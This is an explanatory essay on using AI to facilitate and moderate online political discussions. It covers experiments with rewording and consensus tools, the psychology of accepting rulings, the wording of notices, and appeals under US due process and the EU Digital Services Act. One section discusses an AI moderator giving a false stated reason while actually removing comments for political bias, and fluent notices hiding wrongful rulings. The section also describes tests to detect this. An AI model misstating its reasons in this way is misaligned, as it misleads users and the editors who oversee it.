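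## Can an AI calm a debate without ruling against anyone?

A strike-out tells Ruth that she broke a rule, and a fact-check may tell everyone that she got a figure wrong. Facilitation avoids both, and nobody loses a comment. In the rent-cap thread, it could take several forms:

| Technique | What the model receives | What it produces | Who can refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Ruth's draft and the thread | Politer versions of her comment | Ruth, before she posts |
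| Questions | One person's stated view | Questions about the reasons for it | The person who receives them |
| Restating each side | The thread so far | A summary of both cases | Nobody, unless the forum asks for approval first |
| Missing arguments | The thread and a list of arguments | An argument nobody has raised | Nobody, though people can ignore it |
| Common statements | Everyone's written opinions | A draft for the group to approve | Everyone, by criticising it or voting against it |

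### Rewording a comment before it appears

Much of the later work builds on an experiment that Argyle, Bail and colleagues ran in October 2022 and reported in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (2023). They paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun laws for online chats. In randomly selected chats, one person had an assistant built on the language model GPT-3. At every other turn, the assistant intercepted that person's message, whatever its tone, and offered three alternatives. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was more polite. The writer could send or edit any of these, or keep the original.

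Such an assistant might remove the insult from Ruth's message but keep her opinion, changing "Only an idiot could back this rent cap" to "I can see you want to protect people from rising rents, but I think this cap is a bad idea."

People accepted about two-thirds of the assistant's suggestions. In chats where at least one suggestion came up, the partners of people with the assistant rated their conversations about 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats did. The partners' willingness to respect opponents and hear them out rose by 2.5 points, and by about 6 points in chats long enough for four suggestions. People who used the assistant also became more willing to respect opponents, but they did not rate their own conversations higher. Views on gun policy changed no more than in ordinary chats.

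These gains were modest, and Argyle and colleagues found no remaining effect when they contacted the participants again nearly three months later. The experiment also used private chats between two people, while Ruth and Ben are writing for an audience and may care more about winning.

Most of the benefit went to the person who had no say in the rewording. Ben might feel that Ruth had listened to him when she had only clicked on a sentence. This does little harm if choosing the sentence makes her think about his point, but otherwise the assistant has given him a false impression of her.

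### Asking questions and adding arguments

A facilitator can also ask people to explain themselves. Jundi, Vecchi and colleagues (2025), in *It Is Not Only the Negative that Deserves Attention!*, gave the model Llama 3 instructions based on guidelines for professional moderators and had it reply to people's comments. Raters scored its replies above the professionals' on every quality they assessed, including neutrality and clarity. But when raters saw both replies side by side, they slightly preferred the professional's. The professionals' scores also depended more than the model's did on whether the reply dealt with a problem in the comment, so raters may have scored the model highly for sounding like a good moderator.

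In a Socratic dialogue, the model questions one person in private. *Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, reports two experiments with 5,000 participants in total, in which a model prompted people to spell out the arguments for their views. In the first, people with extreme positions on mental-health-based gun regulation became more moderate than those who did reflective writing or received other kinds of AI help. The second covered abortion, handguns and voter ID, and compared the dialogue with AI grammar correction. Participants with extreme views again became more moderate and also donated more across party lines. Results were mixed a month later. During the conversations, people considered other perspectives more, but their arguments did not get better.

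ArgumentBot works inside the group discussion. *LLM-based bot broadens the range of arguments in online discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) describes two experiments that tested it in the UK, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants. Groups of four or five people spent ten minutes discussing whether to use AI in healthcare. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the discussion with a list of arguments, picked a missing one at random and posted it with the words "Have you considered". The bot did not ask anyone to reply.

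Groups without the bot raised an average of 14.7 different arguments in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second. Groups with the bot labelled as a moderator raised 16.2 and 17.4. In the second experiment, other groups had the bot labelled "AI Moderator", and they raised 16.6. The difference between the two labels could have been due to chance.

The counts exclude the bot's own posts but include arguments that participants picked up from it. Since the bot added three arguments to each discussion and the groups gained between one and two, people may mostly have been repeating what it said. The bot also did not make participation more equal. In the second experiment, most groups with the bot rated the discussion as less representative of their own and others' views, and people felt they had less chance to contribute. AI in healthcare is a fairly open question for most people, but Ruth and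 Ben have already chosen sides and might treat a new argument as an attack by the moderator.

### Drafting a statement both sides can accept

The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, looks for wording that a divided group can endorse. It works in five steps:

1. Each person writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
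2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from those opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. Software combines the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, and shows the group the leading drafts.
5. People vote on them and criticise the winner. The system then drafts revised versions for another vote.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator with 5,734 participants. Participants preferred its statements to those by human mediators and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was modest: *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the AI's statements. Participants' opinions also tended to converge.

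The participants never spoke to one another, so Ruth could not have insulted Ben or got an answer from him about Stockholm. A later essay by Tessler and colleagues, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, acknowledges that this arrangement may do little to build trust or empathy, and that larger groups might end up with short, bland statements. Ruth and Ben could both endorse "tenants need secure homes and the city needs more of them" and be no closer to agreeing on the rent cap.

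In Stanford's Dynamic Deliberation, people keep talking to each other. Between rounds, the AI drafts consensus statements for a vote and proposes what to discuss next, to build on any emerging agreement. According to *Beyond Moderation*, the working paper on the experiment, participants had more nuanced conversations and preferred both the discussion and its outcome. The effects were strongest among people who started with the most extreme views.

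Looking for agreement can backfire when most of a group already leans one way. *Consensus or Diversity?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two facilitators in discussions of Dutch climate policy. One summarised the discussion and suggested compromises, while the other presented the view of someone missing from the group. With the first, more people moved further in the direction their group already favoured. The experiment had only 16 participants, all students on one master's course, so the result is only very weak evidence. But it makes sense that in a group of landlords, the common ground on rent caps would mostly be the landlords' position.

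### What happened when ChatGPT reached Reddit

These experiments were short, and the researchers controlled what the AI did. In an ordinary forum, people can use a chatbot to write their comments without telling anyone. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) examines 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum. It compares the three months before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the same months a year earlier.

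After the release, liberal-leaning users wrote more like Democrats in Congress, and conservative-leaning users more like Republicans. The shift was large enough to move a typical user into the most partisan 30% of their own side, but hostility and toxicity fell. Comments that looked AI-assisted tended to echo the stance of the post they answered. This reinforced views when allies replied to each other and softened disagreement between opponents, but the reinforcing effect was stronger.

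Wang and colleagues had to infer who had used ChatGPT from features such as comment length and predictable wording. For part of the analysis, they treated the least human-looking 30% of comments as AI-assisted, which seems a high share for ChatGPT's first three months. Toxicity also fell in comments they classed as human. They suggest that politer AI-assisted comments changed the tone of the whole forum, although something unrelated to ChatGPT might have calmed it. If they are right, a newspaper that judges its facilitator only by toxicity scores could miss a growing political divide.

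### Simulated debates and eager facilitators

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have language models play every part. In *Scalable Evaluation of Online Facilitation Strategies via Synthetic Simulation of Discussions*, Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2025) gave models invented backgrounds, told some to behave as trolls and added another model as the facilitator. The facilitator made the discussions significantly less toxic. Instructions based on professional guidelines worked little better than telling it to keep the discussion civil.

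These simulations are much weaker evidence than an experiment with people. Developers train language models to be agreeable, and the researchers needed special instructions to make them toxic. A simulated troll that calms down may just be returning to the model's normal behaviour. A language model also rated the toxicity. The simulated users tolerated a facilitator that interrupted at almost every opportunity, which would annoy most people. Tsirmpas and colleagues recommend using such simulations to find faults before a test with people, not to replace that test.

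Models also intervene too readily in real discussions. In *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026) showed excerpts to ten human experts and six open models and asked whether a facilitator should intervene. The experts usually left the discussion alone, while the models chose to intervene much more often, especially to praise or encourage people when nothing was wrong. Newer models may intervene less, but a forum could also limit how often its facilitator speaks or have it wait for a reader's request.

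### Does a facilitator take sides?

Argyle and colleagues present their assistant as a way to use AI without pushing a political agenda. That seems fair, since the assistant didn't change anyone's views on gun policy. A facilitator that chooses which arguments people hear is harder to call neutral.

ArgumentBot picked missing arguments at random, but from a list that two of the researchers had compiled using answers from 66 experts. Suppose a list for the rent-cap debate has 12 arguments against the cap and four in favour, and nobody has raised any of them yet. If the bot picks three at random, all three will oppose the cap in 39% of debates (12/16 × 11/15 × 10/14) and support it in fewer than 1%. The newspaper could have the bot alternate between the sides, but someone still has to decide which arguments go on the list. Vuk and colleagues acknowledge that their list left out fringe opinions,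 and think this may have made people who held them feel less represented. Xia and colleagues based their missing views on a Dutch survey of more than 12,000 people, which gives the public more influence over the list and experts less.

A search for common ground involves similar choices. Imagine a group of three people who support the rent cap and two who oppose it, and a model that predicts their approval of two drafts on a scale from 0 to 10:

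| Draft | Each supporter | Each opponent | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap rents and review the cap in two years | 9 | 3 | 33 | 3 |
| Build more homes first and limit sudden rent rises | 6 | 6 | 30 | 6 |

The first draft wins if the system adds up the scores, and the second wins if it protects whoever is least satisfied. An earlier version of the Habermas Machine tried both kinds of rule. The later version uses rankings, which would also favour the first draft here because three of the five people prefer it. The designer's choice of rule can therefore decide which side gets the statement it wants, even if the model predicts everyone's preferences perfectly.

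The aim of reaching agreement is open to dispute. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people should be free to reason together without a system steering them towards agreement. It also cites Palomo Hernández's point that a system's target, training data and voting method all reflect an idea of what deliberation is for.

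Moving people away from extreme positions can be a political aim too. If Ben wants to freeze every rent in the city and Ruth wants no controls, the middle position is a modest cap, which also has supporters. A facilitator that counts movement towards the middle as success helps those supporters. Extreme views are also sometimes right. Most Americans in the 1830s considered the immediate abolition of slavery extreme.

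The Socratic study shows how hard it is to tell persuasion from reflection. The model put little apparent pressure on people, since it asked them for arguments that supported their own views. Yet the effects were concentrated among people who had little confidence in their opinions, were easily swayed by political leaders and rarely talked to people in the other party. They may have been thinking the issue through for the first time, or just been the easiest to influence.

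### Consent, disclosure and balanced prompts

Defenders of facilitation can reply that people are free to refuse it. Argyle's participants could always send their original message, and people in the Socratic study felt just as much in control as those who received other kinds of help. A forum can also tell everyone that the facilitator is an AI, publish its prompt and have people from both sides check the list of arguments. A debate without a facilitator isn't neutral either, because it favours whoever has the most time to post.

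These are good reasons to prefer open, optional facilitation to the hidden kind. But people may approve words that misrepresent them. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked people in the UK to write about political issues, then edit an AI-written version until it reflected their opinion. They made changes only 23% of the time. Readers who did not know about the AI rated the writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale when the writers had used it, but less angry. In a further experiment, the AI-assisted paragraphs were also slightly more persuasive.

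Most writers said they didn't want to seem more extreme, but warning them that AI could have this effect did not make them edit more. Instructing the model to preserve their position made no significant difference. Choosing the least distorting of several AI versions cut the effect by about half, but people then liked the result less. All the effects were smaller when the model rewrote a finished paragraph than when it worked from notes, and a moderator's rewording tool would normally start from a finished comment. Even so, the newspaper should ask the tool to change only as much of Ruth's comment as is needed to remove the insult.

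People's feeling that they are in control isn't strong evidence that they are. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) gave people an autocomplete tool that deliberately argued for or against social media. They analysed 1,291 writing sessions and interviewed 19 writers. People built on ideas the tool had suggested while feeling that the writing was entirely their own. A biased autocomplete is an extreme case, but a facilitator's questions could also determine what people think about before they have formed a view.

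ArgumentBot worked about as well when people knew it was an AI, so a forum has no good excuse for hiding that fact. But this also means that telling people they are dealing with an AI may not protect them from a biased list.

Who controls the prompts also matters. The Socratic experiments ran on deliberation.io, an open-source platform. *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (The Stanford Daily, 2025) reports that the platform was also part of city proceedings in Washington, D.C. *DELIBERATION.IO* (Pei, Enríquez and colleagues, 2025) explains that whoever sets up a discussion can change the AI's prompts. A city that wants a rent cap could therefore write prompts that make the AI question Ruth's reasons harder than Ben's. Side-swapped pairs could reveal this if people from both sides compare the questions.

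### When the moderator still has to rule

Facilitation works only if people are willing to talk. If Lena meant her remark about Marta and a night outdoors as a point about homelessness, she might welcome clearer wording. If she meant it as a threat, a politer version would still be a threat, and a moderator might be less likely to notice it. The newspaper should remove a threat without first trying to negotiate better phrasing.

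Persistent abuse needs a ruling as well. If someone follows Dana from thread to thread to insult her, summarizing "both sides" would treat the abuse as a position in a debate, and asking more questions would only prolong her contact with the abuser. Tsirmpas and colleagues cite research by Cho and others in which AI facilitators gave people specific and fair feedback but struggled to make them more respectful or cooperative.

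Most cases are milder, and the newspaper can suggest new wording first. If Ruth rejects the suggestion and posts "idiot" anyway, the moderator should apply the ban on personal attacks as usual. It shouldn't add a penalty for rejecting the suggestion, because then she wouldn't be free to refuse it.

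## What makes people accept a decision that goes against them?

When the moderator strikes out Ruth's "idiot", the newspaper would like her to accept the ruling, or at least stay in the debate. Psychologists have studied for half a century why people accept decisions they dislike, mostly in courts and encounters with the police. Much of their answer concerns procedural justice, which means how fairly a decision is made rather than whom it favours.

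*Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) describes how New Jersey discovered by accident in the 1980s how much being heard matters to people. To clear a backlog in its civil courts, the state sent smaller claims over car accidents to compulsory arbitration, with short, informal hearings whose result nobody had to accept. Cases took longer than before, because people who would have settled privately now got a hearing. The share of private settlements fell from 92% to 45%. In surveys, both sides most often said they wanted to tell their side of the story, and they rated this above winning.

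### What people look for in a procedure

The psychologist Tom Tyler identifies four things that matter to people when they deal with judges and police officers. Voice is the chance to give their side before the decision. Neutrality means applying the rules consistently and showing how they led to the result. Respect means courtesy and taking people's rights and concerns seriously. Trust in the decision-maker's motives is the belief that they are sincerely trying to do right by everyone involved.

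Gerald Leventhal, another psychologist, had earlier proposed standards that concern the decision more than how people are treated, including consistency, accuracy, freedom from bias, and correctability, meaning that someone can fix a mistake. *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media* (Cai, Patel and colleagues, 2024) uses these four to define justice in moderation. A moderator can do well by Tyler's standards but badly by Leventhal's, for example by politely asking Ruth what she meant, thanking her for the answer, and still misreading whom she was insulting.

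There is good evidence that procedure affects what people do as well as what they tell researchers. MacCoun cites a study of federal court arbitration in nine states, where people could accept the arbitrator's award or go to trial. Their choice was more strongly associated with how fair they found the procedure (0.47 on a standardised scale) than with the size of the award (0.20). People may rate a procedure as fairer when they like the result, but laboratory experiments that varied the two separately also found that procedure matters.

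An AI moderator could offer some of this. Before ruling on Lena's remark about a night outdoors, it could hide the comment and ask her what she meant. A paid reviewer with hundreds of cases a day has no time to do that. Katsaros, Kim and Tyler (2023), in *Online Content Moderation*, reviewed the research and concluded that algorithms and procedural justice don't inherently conflict. They think platforms can build the features that procedural justice requires into automated decisions.

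Trustworthy motives are harder for an AI moderator to demonstrate. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?*, a study of American courts, found that legitimacy depended more on whether people thought judges were trustworthy and cared about the public than on whether they thought judges listened and decided impartially. Ruth is unlikely to believe that a language model cares about her, however warmly it writes. She may judge the newspaper's motives instead, so it would help if the newspaper named an editor who is responsible for the moderator and answers complaints about it.

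### When acceptance is undeserved

An authority has perceived legitimacy when people accept its right to decide, and justified legitimacy when it deserves that acceptance, for example because it applies a defensible rule accurately and corrects its mistakes. MacCoun warns that people's concern for being heard and respected leaves them open to manipulation, because an institution can offer both while giving them nothing else.

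The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker, who began this research in the 1970s, distinguished process control, which is influence over what evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears, from decision control, which is influence over the outcome. Lena would have process control if the moderator asked for her explanation. But if no explanation ever changed a ruling, asking would only make her feel better about a decision already made. The newspaper can check whether explanations matter by counting how often the moderator changes its provisional ruling after hearing from the author.

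A language model's fluency makes this problem worse. Suppose a newspaper removes 1,000 comments, 100 of them wrongly. With a plain notice, 30 of those 100 commenters complain, and editors discover 30 mistakes. With a more persuasive notice written by a language model, only 10 complain. Acceptance has risen, but so has the number of undiscovered mistakes, from 70 to 90.

A forum shouldn't choose its moderation notices only by how many people accept the rulings. It could test each notice on a mix of correct and deliberately incorrect rulings, using volunteers who know the rules. A good notice makes people more likely to accept correct rulings and to spot incorrect ones. A notice that raises acceptance of both equally isn't helping people judge whether a ruling is correct.

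Tao Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, argues that platforms should aim for legitimate rulings and not judge language models by accuracy alone. Huang argues that accuracy means little in hard cases and that models contribute most by explaining rulings, informing human reviewers and helping users take part. This is persuasive for a case like Colin's, but only if "legitimate" means justified. In an easy case, such as when a model mistakes a quotation for an insult, even a good explanation does not make up for the error.

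### Who decides, and whether people agree

In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) measured how much the choice of decision-maker affects how legitimate people consider a moderation decision. They showed 93 American Facebook users four decisions each, on posts that had sharply divided people in an earlier survey. The posts involved possible hate speech, misinformation or incitement to violence. The researchers randomly chose whether each post stayed up or came down, and whether they attributed the decision to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants then rated the process on trust, fairness and three related questions, which were combined into a scale with a 20-point range.

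| Difference | Effect on perceived legitimacy |
|---|---|
| Expert panel instead of algorithm | +1.81 |
| Expert panel instead of user jury | +1.68 |
| Expert panel instead of contractor | +1.02 (could be chance) |
| One step more agreement with the ruling, on a five-point scale | +1.87 |
| Full agreement instead of full disagreement | about +7.4 |

Replacing an algorithm with an expert panel had about the same effect as moving someone one step towards agreeing with the ruling. Using experts did not clearly reduce the effect of disagreeing with the ruling, which was similar for all four processes.

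This may not contradict the court research, in which procedure often matters more than outcome, because Pan and colleagues varied only a short description of who decided. Nobody had a hearing or received a reasoned explanation, and the participants' own posts were not at stake. The experiment shows that changing the name of the decision-maker has little effect, but it did not test how much treating people better would help. Acceptance may be especially hard to win in politics, though. Pan and colleagues cite research in which strong moral convictions made people's views of a court's legitimacy depend more on the outcome.

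People also distinguished impartiality from trustworthiness. When they compared the four, 51% chose the algorithm as the most impartial, often because it has no beliefs or agenda. But only 30% chose it as the most trustworthy, and 34% chose it as the least trustworthy, mainly because they thought it lacked human understanding or performed badly. A newspaper that advertises its AI moderator as unbiased therefore addresses a doubt that many readers don't have and leaves their doubts about its competence unanswered.

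### When a jury is as good as experts

Pan and colleagues' juries did badly partly because participants worried that anyone could be on them. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would rate better juries more highly. In the summer of 2023, they asked 3,000 Americans to rate the legitimacy of imaginary panels that would decide whether online content was harmfully misleading. They told participants to assume they disagreed with the panel's decision, because legitimacy matters most in that case. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

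| Who decides | Rating |
|---|---|
| 30 people representing the nation, who pass a knowledge test and discuss the case | 4.21 |
| Three experts on the subject, judging separately | 4.17 |
| 30 people balanced by party, who pass the test and discuss the case | 4.15 |
| Three people balanced by party, with no test or discussion | 3.61 |
| Three users of the platform, with no test or discussion | 3.15 |
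| A computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| A coin flip | 2.78 |

The ratings of the top three panels in the table did not differ significantly. Increasing a jury from three people to 30 raised its rating, but increasing it to 3,000 did not raise it further. Republicans rated experts lower than Democrats did. They also preferred the best-rated juries to experts who discussed the case, while Democrats preferred the experts. Choosing experts could therefore reassure Democrats more than Republicans.

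The algorithm scored only slightly higher than a coin flip. But participants never saw it make a decision, and the term "computer algorithm" may not have made them think of a language model that reads the thread and gives reasons. The question was also factual, and expertise is easier to recognise on factual questions than in a dispute over whether "racist" is a personal attack.

A newspaper can't convene such a jury for every ruling. If 30 people spend ten minutes each on a comment, one ruling takes five hours of their time. Martel and colleagues suggest that panels could instead help set the standards for training and testing an automated system. We don't know whether people would then trust the system more, because the experiment didn't include that combination.

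### Do people still prefer human moderators?

Before chatbots became common, some researchers expected people to prefer AI in politics because it would seem less biased. *Can AI Enhance People's Support for Online Moderation* (2021) tested this in six experiments with 6,728 people in the United States, Spain and Poland. Contrary to the preregistered prediction, people saw human moderators as more just than AI in every task tested except recommending news. People were also no more open to opposing political information when it was attributed to AI.

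In a Cornell University study described in Newswise's *Users Question AI's Ability to Moderate Online Harassment*, people questioned an AI's decision more than a human's when it was unclear whether a comment was harassment. These unclear cases cause the most trouble in political threads.

Later evidence is mixed. Barr's *Tackling misleading incivility online* summarises a survey experiment with Austrian internet users that again found more trust in human moderators. But *Perceptions of AI as a Misinformation Moderator* reports two experiments, with 698 people in total, that had different results. In the first, people thought an AI moderator was less effective than a human when it argued that misinformation was harmful. In the second, a year later, this gap had disappeared. Attitudes to AI may have changed, but other differences between the experiments could also explain the result.

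What people do may also differ from what they tell researchers. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) followed Reddit users after 11.8 million removals between 2021 and 2025, and compared notices from bots, moderators' personal accounts and accounts shared by a moderation team. People were more likely to keep posting without breaking the rules again after a bot's notice. On a scale from 0 to 1, the bots' average score for this was 0.045 higher than the personal accounts' and 0.078 higher than the team accounts'. People were most likely to post much less, or to stop, after a notice from a team account.

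Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's notice less personally, while a team account seems neither clearly human nor clearly automated and leaves them feeling that there is nobody to argue with. But they didn't ask users about this, and bots handled a different mix of cases. More than half of the bots' notices concerned account problems, such as being too new to post, compared with roughly one in six from personal accounts, and few people feel judged by a rule about the age of their account. The bots' advantage appeared for every type of violation and was larger for harmful content, but bots may still have handled the most obvious cases within each type.

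The researchers also identified bots by looking for "bot" or "auto" in the username, so many of them were probably simple filters. None of these studies compares a current language model with human moderators on heated political comments. The preference for humans has not clearly reversed, but experiments done before ChatGPT can't show whether it is still as strong.

### Strictness and resentment

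The amount of moderation affects how people feel about moderators too. In *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance*, Weld, Leibmann and colleagues (2024) used a language model to classify 1.89 million Reddit posts and comments by people discussing their own community's moderators. In most kinds of community, a removal rate 3 percentage points higher was associated with a 9-point increase in the share of these posts and comments that were negative.

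News-sharing communities were an exception, as stricter enforcement there was associated with more favourable views of moderators. That is encouraging for a newspaper, although people who join a Reddit community to share articles may want something different from people who argue in the comments below them. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Weld and colleagues adjusted for a community's size and topic, but a community that turns hostile will both need more removals and complain more about its moderators. People thought better of moderators who were active members of the community. An AI moderator can't be a member, but the editor responsible for it could take part in the discussions.

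The penalty also affects how fair a decision seems. Cai and colleagues asked 200 Americans to rate the fairness of decisions to remove posts and either warn or permanently ban the people who wrote them. For racist or sexist posts that were legal, warnings averaged about 4.2 out of 5 and bans about 3.7. For illegal posts connected with terrorism, respondents rated bans slightly fairer than warnings. Ruth's "idiot" is far milder than any of these posts, so the results support starting with a light penalty.

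### What a useful notice contains

In 2019 Shagun Jhaver and colleagues studied the explanations that Reddit users received after removals. According to *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), the study found that explanations helped guide people's later behaviour, and that it made no significant difference whether a human or a bot wrote them. Fewer later removals are welcome, but Zhou and colleagues point out that continued participation doesn't show whether people have accepted the rule or learned to get around it. Someone who starts spelling "idiot" in a way the moderator misses would also have fewer removals.

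The wording of a notice can make a decision easier or harder to accept. Zhou and colleagues cite research by Gonçalves and others in which sending people to general community guidelines made a removal seem less fair. In their own data, notices that explained causes and reasons were associated with fewer repeat violations, while longer and more elaborate notices were associated with more, especially after harmful content. Moderators may write at greater length to people who have behaved worse, so the length itself may not cause the repeat violations. Still, there is little reason to send Ruth a long notice.

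Suppose Ruth had written, "Only an idiot would deny that Stockholm's queue runs to years," just after Ben denied it, and the moderator had removed the whole comment. A poor notice would be:

> Your comment violated our Community Guidelines. We want this space to be safe and respectful for everyone, so we ask that you review the guidelines before posting again. Repeated violations may lead to suspension.

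Ruth can't tell from this which comment the newspaper means, what was wrong with it or whether her opinion of rent caps was the problem. If she already suspects the newspaper of favouring the cap, she will probably assume that it was. A better notice would be:

> We removed your 6:12 p.m. comment on the rent cap. "Only an idiot would deny" breaks rule 2, which bans insults to other readers. You were replying to Ben, so we read it as aimed at him. Your point about Stockholm breaks no rule. You can edit the comment and post it again now. This removal doesn't count towards a suspension. An AI moderator made this decision. If it misread you, you can reply here and an editor will review the decision by noon tomorrow.

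The second notice is longer, but every sentence gives Ruth something to check or do. It states that the ruling assumes she meant Ben, so she can correct this if she was answering someone else. It also separates the insult from her argument, which matters most to someone who expects political bias. The promise about the editor has to be true, or the notice would gain her acceptance by deceiving her.

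### Is the stated reason the real one?

The better notice tells Ruth that her comment was removed because of an insult. But a model's stated reason may not be the real one, and this model may have removed the comment because of the side she was on.

A forum can test the stated reason for a removal by changing the comment and running the model again. First, it deletes the words cited in the notice. If the model still removes what remains, "Stockholm's queue runs to years", the insult didn't decide the case. If the model now leaves the comment up, the insult was necessary for the ruling but may not have been sufficient. The forum then tries the same insult in a comment supporting the rent cap. If the model leaves that version up, Ruth's politics contributed to the ruling and the notice omitted this.

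Human moderators can also be wrong about why they reached a decision, and a judge's written opinion may leave out some of what influenced the judge. Stated reasons are still useful, because Ruth can compare the reason with the rule and with her own words. If Ben calls someone an idiot next week and nothing happens, she can point to the notice she received. The newspaper should keep past rulings and test the model against them, because the model has no access to Ruth's notice unless someone supplies it.

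But checking reasons one at a time can't reveal selective enforcement. Suppose the moderator removes 40 insults from opponents of the rent cap and overlooks 40 equally bad ones from supporters. Each of the 40 notices would quote a real insult and cite the right rule, so every commenter who checked would find the explanation correct. The newspaper would discover the bias only by examining the comments the moderator left up.

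## How should appeals against an AI moderator work?

The better of the two notices included a promise that an editor would review Ruth's case by noon the next day. To keep that promise, the newspaper has to decide how long an editor should spend on one deleted comment, and whether the AI moderator may do some of the reviewing.

Lawyers treat these as questions of due process, the procedure an authority owes people when it takes something from them. In the United States, the constitutional right to due process binds only governments, not private newspapers or platforms. But courts have spent decades working out how officials who make huge numbers of routine decisions should correct their mistakes, and a forum can use the results.

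### What a fair hearing includes

In *Some Kind of Hearing* (1975), the US appeals judge Henry Friendly listed the protections that a hearing before a government agency might offer. Ballotpedia's summary of the list begins with an unbiased tribunal, notice of the proposed action and the grounds for it, and a chance to argue against it. It then includes the rights to present evidence, know the opposing evidence, cross-examine hostile witnesses and have a lawyer. The tribunal should also decide only on the evidence presented and keep a record.

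Much of this would cost the newspaper little. To decide only on the evidence, the editor looks at the comment, the thread and the rule, not at how often Ruth has argued against rent caps. The newspaper should save the policy prompt and the model version with the comment, because otherwise nobody could reproduce the ruling after the supplier's next update.

Cross-examination is less useful, because Ruth would learn less by questioning the model than the newspaper would by running it again on the same comment with the insult removed. It would be absurd to involve a lawyer in an appeal over a single use of "idiot", though a campaign appealing a suspension will probably have one.

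### A deleted comment and a suspended campaign

Giving everyone everything on Friendly's list would be slow and expensive. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) sets out three factors for deciding how much procedure a case needs:

1. How much the person stands to lose.
2. How likely the current procedure is to go wrong, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk.
3. What the safeguard would cost the government in money and administrative work.

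In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government could stop disability payments before offering a full hearing. Anyone who won the later hearing was entitled to full retroactive relief, according to the encyclopedia entry *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)*.

A deleted comment usually fits that pattern. Ruth can remove the insult and post again within minutes, so she loses little by waiting for a review. But a campaign whose account is suspended the day before a vote can't use it to reach supporters while they decide whether to turn out, and even a thorough hearing afterward can't undo that.

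Suppose 5% of comment removals and 5% of campaign account suspensions are wrong, and having a person check each one beforehand would cut that to 1%. A check takes $2 of staff time for a comment and $50 for a campaign account. Every 100 checks prevent four mistakes, so preventing one costs $50 for comments and $1,250 for accounts. Fifty dollars is a lot to pay to save someone from reposting a comment, but $1,250 is very little to keep a campaign online on the eve of an election. A platform also has far fewer campaign accounts than comments.

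The two cases therefore call for different procedures, perhaps like these:

| | Deleted comment | Campaign account, day before a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | The model rules alone | A person checks the case and contacts the campaign |
| During the appeal | The comment stays hidden | The account stays up, and only the disputed post is hidden |
| How the author replies | A short written answer | A phone call or live chat |
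| Who decides | One editor | A senior editor who had no part in the suspension |
| Deadline | The next day | One hour |

A platform can't always wait before it acts. For example, if hackers take over a candidate's account and start posting fake investment offers, the platform should lock the account at once and then call the campaign right away. The one-hour deadline matters even more in this case, because the campaign already can't use the account.

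Urgent review also needs staff who are on duty, speak the language and have the power to restore an account. In Brazil, Meta promised human review within two hours for the campaigns' advertising accounts, but only after a court intervened. Any candidate should be able to register for such a service before the campaign begins, because the service will favour established parties if only they know whom to call. The newspaper should also let ordinary readers mark an appeal as urgent, since a wrongly deleted comment may contain the correct closing time for a polling station.

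### What EU law requires

EU law provides for three stages of appeal, set out in the final text of the Digital Services Act published by the Council of the EU.

Article 17 requires a company that hosts other people's posts to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it penalises someone for illegal content or for breaking its terms. The company must give the facts and the rule it relied on, disclose any use of automated tools, and explain how to contest the decision. The duty covers reduced reach as well as removals and suspensions, so a platform that hides a campaign's posts from its followers must tell the campaign why. Mass commercial spam is exempt.

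Article 20 gives people at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. If a complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means".

Someone who is still dissatisfied can take the case to an independent dispute body of their choice under Article 21. The body normally has up to 90 days to decide, or 180 in highly complex cases. It charges the user little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. Its decision binds neither side, and the user can still go to court.

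Small companies are mostly exempt from Articles 20 and 21. The Act's preamble suggests that a comments section may be too minor a feature to make a newspaper an online platform. The local paper may therefore have to give Ruth reasons but not an appeal. Even on the largest platforms, the Act offers little help to a campaign suspended the day before a vote, because Article 20 sets no deadline in hours and an outside body's ruling could arrive months after the count.

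### How often appeals succeed

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026) puts that at about 30% of the 165 million decisions people had contested through the platforms' own systems. Stieffatre's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years to challenge 50* reports that 99% of moderation decisions in the EU in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms rather than the law directly. In the same six months, outside bodies examined more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned 52% of the platforms' decisions.

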